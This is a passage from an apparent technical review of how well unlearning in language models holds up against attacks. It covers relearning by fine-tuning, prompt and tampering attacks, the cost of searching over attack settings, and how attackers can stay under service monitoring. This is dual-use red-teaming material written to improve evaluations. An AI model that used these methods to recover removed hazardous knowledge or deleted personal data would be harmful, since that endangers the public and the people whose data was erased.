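*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) uses a much simpler relearning test, which fine-tunes unlearned models on TOFU's forget set for one epoch, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and one random seed. Its unlearning method makes the model's predictions on the forget set highly uncertain, and stops increasing the uncertainty for each token once it is high enough. The method trains only LoRA adapters and repeatedly repairs the model on retained data during unlearning.

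BLADE's overall score fell by an average of 69% across two model sizes and three forget sets, while the score of PDU, the strongest competing method on TOFU, fell by 61%. One attack setting is enough to show that BLADE is susceptible to relearning, as Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge, but not that PDU is more durable. A different seed or learning rate could easily reverse a difference of 8 percentage points, and each method might have a different worst setting.

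The overall score also makes it hard to tell what the attack recovered. It is the harmonic mean of the model's usefulness, one minus the probability the model gives the forgotten answers, and one minus the overlap between its replies and those answers. For the smaller model and the smallest forget set, these were 0.599, 0.998 and 0.962, which gives a score of 0.808. A 69% fall would take the score to 0.25. That could happen if the attack raised the probability and overlap to about 0.81 without reducing usefulness, or if it recovered nothing and reduced usefulness to 0.10. The first is much more likely after such brief training, but reporting the three parts separately would show which happened.

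The amount of training in one epoch also varies, because the forget sets contain 40, 200 and 400 questions. With a batch size of 32, which the paper uses for most of its other fine-tuning, one epoch would take 2, 7 and 13 steps. Since the attacker trains on the same facts used in the test, some of the apparent recovery is probably new learning, and the experiment has no retrained model for comparison.

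Toufikuzzaman and colleagues examined the developer's settings much more thoroughly than the attacker's. They varied five of BLADE's settings over eight values each on three benchmarks, for a total of 120 runs, and found that its performance was mostly stable. Testing whether its resistance to attack is similarly stable would require varying the attacker's settings too.

### Long attacks on models that never learned the material

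A developer can also remove hazardous text before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tests this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models trained on filtered data withstood fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, which the team describes as more than ten times better than existing defences added after training. Filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

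Filtering provides a different kind of resistance from the one TAR aims for. A filtered model resembles a retrained one, so an attacker should find little to recover, and the attack measures how hard it is to teach the subject from scratch. Better settings should speed up the teaching, but they can't bring back facts that were never in the weights. With TAR, a good schedule was enough to recover knowledge that was still in the weights.

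The number of training steps doesn't fully describe an attack, because a long run with a poor learning rate can achieve less than a short run with a good one. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that papers on defences often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defences withstood several hundred in independent tests.

### Choosing settings without the answers

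An attacker often lacks the answers that researchers use to pick the best setting, but can still measure the model's general usefulness with a public exam and watch the loss during training. In the attacks on TAR, the loss showed within the first few steps that something had gone wrong. Watching the loss helps the attacker rule out settings that break the model, but a low training loss doesn't prove that forgotten facts have returned, since the model may only have memorised the attacker's data.

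To tell whether knowledge has come back, the attacker needs questions with known answers that they keep out of the training data. A small number is enough if the attack works well. With 20 four-option questions, a model that is guessing gets at least 9 right about 4% of the time, while a model with 60% accuracy does so about 94% of the time. If the attacker tried 40 settings that failed to recover the knowledge, one or two would likely reach 9 by chance, and another 20 questions would usually expose them.

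For hazardous knowledge, such questions are easy to find, because WMDP is public and textbooks contain many more. They are harder to find for someone who wants one patient's deleted record. That attacker could practise on records they already know, as in the earlier attacks. But Qi and colleagues found that success can vary from one random seed to the next, so a setting that worked on one set of records may need several runs on another.

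An attack's success is easiest to check when the goal is to stop a model from refusing. The attacker can see whether the model has complied, or have another language model judge the replies, as Hossain and colleagues did. This is another reason to be cautious about applying their results to forgotten facts.

### What a search costs

Trying many training settings takes little computation for small models, so computing time is a poor reason to test only one setting on TOFU. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that ten epochs of gradient ascent on TOFU's largest forget set took 1.1 minutes for a model with one billion parameters and 3.3 minutes for one with three billion, using a single H100, a high-end AI processor. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data takes about the same amount of computation, so 40 one-epoch attacks would need about 4 minutes of training for the smaller model and 13 for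 the larger one, plus the time to load and test them.

Larger models and longer attacks need more compute. Qi and colleagues used the TAR creators' code and four H100 GPUs for each 1,000-step attack on the eight-billion-parameter TAR model. Hossain and colleagues reduced their search for training settings to 30 attempts for their two largest models, which had 32 and 70 billion parameters. They didn't search for the best settings for an attack that optimises the model's input representations, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as fine-tuning.

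But an attacker can stop runs early if they go wrong and use the saved steps on promising settings. Even if every run finished, 40 runs split evenly among the benchmark's six step counts would take about 13,000 steps in total. That is not much more than the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, although the steps may differ in size. A developer who claims that a model withstands 10,000 steps should therefore say whether the attacker could have divided them among many short runs.

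The search for effective training settings also has to succeed only once. After Qi and colleagues published their warm-up schedule, anyone with the TAR model could use it without repeating their experiments. The effort of searching may deter the first attacker, but later ones need only do the final training run, so a developer shouldn't count on it to protect a popular model for long.

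## How evaluations separate closed-source from open-source attackers

An attacker who wants to search over training settings needs a model they can train. Evaluators usually assume that attackers have one only if the developer released the weights, and they classify all other attackers as closed-source. This distinction is useful because changing a model's weights usually recovers far more unlearned knowledge than changing the questions does. But some customers of closed services can also train the model, and the company that hosts a closed model may have better access than most people who download an open one.

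### Access between the two categories

The table lists the common cases, roughly from weaker to stronger access. The order isn't strict, since a service may offer fine-tuning but hide its output probabilities.

| What the attacker can reach | Who typically has it | Attacks it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text replies | Any customer | Repeated sampling, rewritten questions, looking for refusals |
| Output probabilities | Customers of some services | Ranking possible answers, membership tests, training a student model |
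| Fine-tuning without the weights | Customers of some services | Relearning |
| Unlearned weights | Anyone, after an open release | Rounding, removing directions, unusual token splits, relearning with any settings |
| Original and unlearned weights | The hosting company; anyone who saved an older open release | Reconstruction from the weight difference, text extraction with both models |

A fine-tuning customer has less control than someone with the weights. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer supplies at least ten examples and can set the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier. These settings don't include the optimiser or the warm-up schedule that made the attack on TAR reliable. But OpenAI keeps a copy of the model from each of the last three epochs, so an attacker could test all three and use the one that recovered the most unlearned knowledge.

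A hosting company has the strongest access in the table, even if the model is closed-source to everyone else. Someone who saved an older open release has the same files. They can get hazardous knowledge directly from the older model, but comparing that model with the update may reveal whose data the developer deleted. Publishing an unlearned update of an open model can therefore create a privacy risk that hardly existed before.

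### What providers offered in 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to do so on 7 May 2026. Those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

Google offers the same kind of training for its Gemini models (*Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, Google Cloud), but newer models may require approval. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer who could find only Gemini 2.5 models in the list asked for permission to tune a 3.1 model.

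Output probabilities are also hard to get from some of OpenAI's models. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message saying that probabilities aren't supported for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got probabilities from GPT-5.1 by turning reasoning off. Customers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, so these models probably don't return probabilities.

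Even with GPT-5.1, the developer was asking for the probabilities of text the model had generated. A membership test on a document needs the probabilities of text the attacker supplies, so saying that a service "returns probabilities" is too vague.

In the closed-source case that Li and colleagues defined in 2024, customers see logits, which is more access than some of the leading services give. A provider can also change an attacker's category by changing the access it offers, even if the model stays the same. A provider that tested a model as closed-source and later offered fine-tuning would need to test it again.

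### Simulating a closed service

Researchers usually study closed-source attacks by downloading an open model, making it unlearn something, and attacking it without using its weights, as Gupta et al. and Rybak et al. did. They rarely attack a real service that has unlearned something. Using an open model lets other teams repeat the experiment and avoids having to guess what a provider removed. But it leaves out most of what surrounds a model on a real service, including filters on questions and answers, rate limits, and monitoring that can get an account closed.

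These omissions matter most for attacks that use many queries. REBEL tries up to 4,220 versions of each question. If a service allowed 1,000 queries a day, one question would take more than four days, and all 400 TOFU questions would take one account over four and a half years. If monitoring flagged a random 0.1% of the queries, the chance of finishing one question without being flagged would be

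$$0.999^{4220} \approx 1.5\%.$$

Both the limit and the flagging rate are invented. An attacker could also open more accounts, or run the search on a similar open model and send only the best few questions to the real service. The second approach depends on how well the questions transfer between models, which an attack run directly on the target doesn't measure.

The researchers also know what the model has unlearned. This makes little difference for hazardous knowledge, since anyone can guess that a provider might remove virology, but a large one for a private deletion request, which an outsider may not know exists.

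These omissions make the simulated attacker too strong, but others make it too weak. A real service may let the model search the web, which could supply a fact that its weights no longer contain. The service may also run a quantized model, whose rounded weights can leak more of the unlearned knowledge.

### Comparing prompts with changes to the weights

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of attack on the same models. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology and saved each model at eight points during unlearning. The public TAR model brought the total to 65.

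Five of the attacks added text to the question:

- a handwritten introduction presenting the questions as an expert-checked answer key;
- PAIR, in which another language model proposes some text and revises it according to the results;
- BEAST, which builds the text token by token using the model's probabilities;
- GCG and AutoPrompt, which use gradients to choose the tokens.

Each attack had to find one short text that worked for every question. This avoids the steering problem in REBEL's biology test, because such a text can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions.

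An attack that changes only the prompt may still need to read the model's internals, so it isn't necessarily a closed-source attack. GCG and AutoPrompt, for example, need gradients, which an ordinary service doesn't provide.

The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two perturbed its activations, either at the token embeddings or in a later layer. One pruned 15% of the weights, and one fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text. The last two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one with LoRA and the other by updating all the weights.

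To compare methods, Che and colleagues gave each model an unlearning score:

$$\frac{\big[W(\theta_o) - W(\theta_u)\big] - \big[U(\theta_o) - U(\theta_u)\big]}{W(\theta_o) - W_{\text{chance}}}.$$

$W$ is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and $U$ is an average of three tests of general ability. A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on the biology questions and has lost no general ability. The table shows the highest-scoring model for each method, with biology accuracy in percent.

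| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

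LAT trains the model against disturbances to its internal representations. ELM trains it to imitate a model without knowledge of the subject. Representation rerouting (RR) turns the model's representations of the subject in unrelated directions, and PB&J removes directions that matter mainly for the forget set.

The best prompt attack raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points across the eight unlearning methods, while the best tampering attack raised it by 34. Che and colleagues say that fine-tuning can undo current unlearning methods within 16 steps. Some of the attacks they list ran for 25 or 50 steps, but the claim is well supported, because a single step on 64 harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That step could hardly have taught the model so much hazardous biology, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

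#### Bounding and predicting prompt attacks

The stronger of the two fine-tuning attacks on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The team then repeated the comparison with a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only team members affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. This is a better test because a real attacker might use a method that the evaluators have never seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

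That doesn't mean a new unlearning method has a 92% chance of following the pattern. Nearly all the models are snapshots from eight training runs, so the five exceptions could all come from one method or be spread across five. All the models also started from the same version of Llama.

Fine-tuning on biology papers gives a cautious upper estimate of what prompts can do, but it doesn't show which method resists prompts best. For example, GradDiff had the lowest accuracy under prompt attacks and the second-highest under tampering. The attacks whose success tracked that of prompts were the gentler ones, which were disturbing internal numbers, pruning, and fine-tuning on unrelated text. When four attacks were used to predict the worst prompt result, including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, and the share of variation explained from 59% to 69%.

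Che and colleagues also grouped the attacks by which models they succeeded against. Pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text were grouped with the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. The main division was between fine-tuning on biology and everything else. The most important distinction may therefore be whether an attacker can train the model on relevant data, which both a fine-tuning customer and someone who has the weights can do.

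### When passing the open-source test is not enough

Anyone with the weights can also ask the model questions. If two attackers have the same models and data, and $R(a)$ is the amount that attack $a$ recovers, then

$$\max_{a \in \text{closed}} R(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \text{open}} R(a).$$

A model that withstands every open-source attack must therefore withstand every closed-source one. But evaluators try only a few attacks of each kind, so the best open-source attack they try may score lower than the best closed-source one. On the original Llama, for example, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%.

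The study by Che and colleagues provides little evidence on whether models that resist tampering also resist prompts, because TAR alone came close to passing the tampering test. Prompts raised TAR's accuracy by only one point, but Qi and colleagues recovered supposedly forgotten biology knowledge from the first version of TAR just by using the usual chat format. Anyone who tests a model by fine-tuning it should also try ordinary prompts, which take little effort.

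The inequality also assumes that both attackers have the same models. A customer who saved answers from the original model has information that an attacker with only the unlearned weights lacks. The dispute over how often this happens matters directly for the closed-source case.

A model that passes may also fail when the attacker's goal or the subject changes. For example, it could resist relearning but still reveal a deleted name by refusing questions about it. On a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute, Che and colleagues found that the success of tampering attacks on WMDP did little to predict a model's result beyond what its ordinary WMDP score already predicted.

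Inferring open-source robustness from closed-source robustness is much riskier than the reverse. RR held accuracy to 28% under every prompt attack, but accuracy rose to 66% under tampering, so passing a closed-source evaluation is almost no evidence of how a model would hold up if attackers had its weights.

### Which attacker should count

Che and colleagues argue for testing beyond the expected conditions, as engineers do when they design a building to bear several times its intended load. Thieves may steal a closed model's weights, and someone may invent a better prompt attack after release. But a developer who insists on this standard may have to reject methods that work well for a hosted service. TAR was the only method that came close to withstanding tampering, but it scored 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.76 for RR and 0.78 for the original model.

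Anyone can fine-tune an openly released model, so matching the test to the deployment means testing the worst case. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't describe any tampering attacks run before the company released the weights.

For a hosted model, the choice depends on the chance $p$ that an attacker will be able to train it. Using the results for RR and RMU, the expected accuracy after an attack is

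$$0.28(1-p) + 0.66p \quad\text{for RR}, \qquad 0.34(1-p) + 0.57p \quad\text{for RMU}.$$

These are equal at $p = 0.4$. RMU would do better on a worst-case test, but a provider that estimated $p$ to be below 0.4 would do better with RR. The calculation treats every point of accuracy as equally harmful, which is doubtful for weapons knowledge, but it shows that the two approaches can lead to different choices of method.

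#### Means reasonably likely to be used

European privacy law has a test that depends on the attacker's circumstances. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applies it in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) to decide when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. For everyone in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract their data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries even by accident, must be insignificant.

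Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The relevant factors include the training data and procedure, how the developer releases the model, what other information an attacker could get, how much time and money that would take, and the available technology. An attack that needs a few fine-tuning steps on public papers would be hard to dismiss for an open release, while one that needs the original weights might be easier to dismiss if the developer had never shared them.

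The EDPB accepts that an internal model for employees may need less testing than a public one. But in the same opinion it tells regulators to consider direct access to the model and the possibility of unintended disclosure, so a provider can't assume that its weights will stay private. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October, warn against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation and do not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. A licence that forbids fine-tuning would therefore be weak protection on its own. Even a legal ban may not count if there is good evidence that people would ignore it.

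The draft also describes a choice similar to the one between worst-case and matched testing. Under its "simplified" approach, an organisation ignores differences in what people can access, so it may treat anonymous data as personal. Under the "contextual" approach, it examines each party's capabilities, but may wrongly call data anonymous because it missed something a party could do. The EDPB suggests that organisations can start with the simplified approach and then examine only the methods that worked. This would also suit unlearning evaluations, which couldStart by giving testers full access and knowledge, then assess who could realistically carry out the successful attacks.

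These documents don't establish whether unlearning satisfies a request for erasure. The draft explicitly avoids interpreting erasure rules, and neither document covers hazardous knowledge that isn't about a person.

### What a comparable evaluation must state

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* nearly separates the effect of having training data from the effect of having the weights. Its three attackers all try to identify the deleted class using the unlearned model, without the original. One has the weights and a little training data, the second has only the weights, and the third has only output probabilities. The second and third run the same kind of attack, but the second generates examples with gradients and the third by trial and error, so differences in their results mostly reflect access to the weights.

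Most evaluations change several things at once, and readers need seven pieces of information to notice this. The table lists them for Che and colleagues' main comparison.

| What to state | Prompt attacks | Fine-tuning on biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Models held | Unlearned model | Unlearned model |
| Output type or other access | Text, probabilities or gradients | Weights |
| Data | 64 multiple-choice questions | 64 or 400 papers |
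| Known developer settings | None needed | None needed |
| Search budget | Up to 25,600 forward passes through the model | 1 to 50 training steps, in eight preset configurations |
| Reference model | Original model | Original model |
| Measure of success | Rise in WMDP biology accuracy | Rise in WMDP biology accuracy |

The attacks differ in access, data and compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. The difference in compute probably doesn't explain why fine-tuning did better, since most of the prompt attacks used far more of it.

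The search budget should cover the attacker's own settings and how the team chose them. Otherwise a reader may attribute a gap between attackers entirely to weight access when part of it comes from settings, such as the selection fraction that Sui and colleagues changed on CIFAR. The same problem would arise if a team searched over 40 settings for one attacker and tried only one for the other.

Ideally, the reference model should be retrained without the data to be forgotten. Where retraining costs too much, a model trained on filtered data, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, could be used instead. The EDPB's draft guidelines describe much the same control in a legal context. To check whether a conclusion about a person depends on their records, an organisation can regenerate the anonymised data without those records and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, it came from general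 patterns rather than that person's data.

To judge an attack's success, readers need more than a single figure such as "84% recovered". They need the score before and after the attack, the score that guessing would give, the reference model's score after the same attack, and a measure of general ability after the attack.
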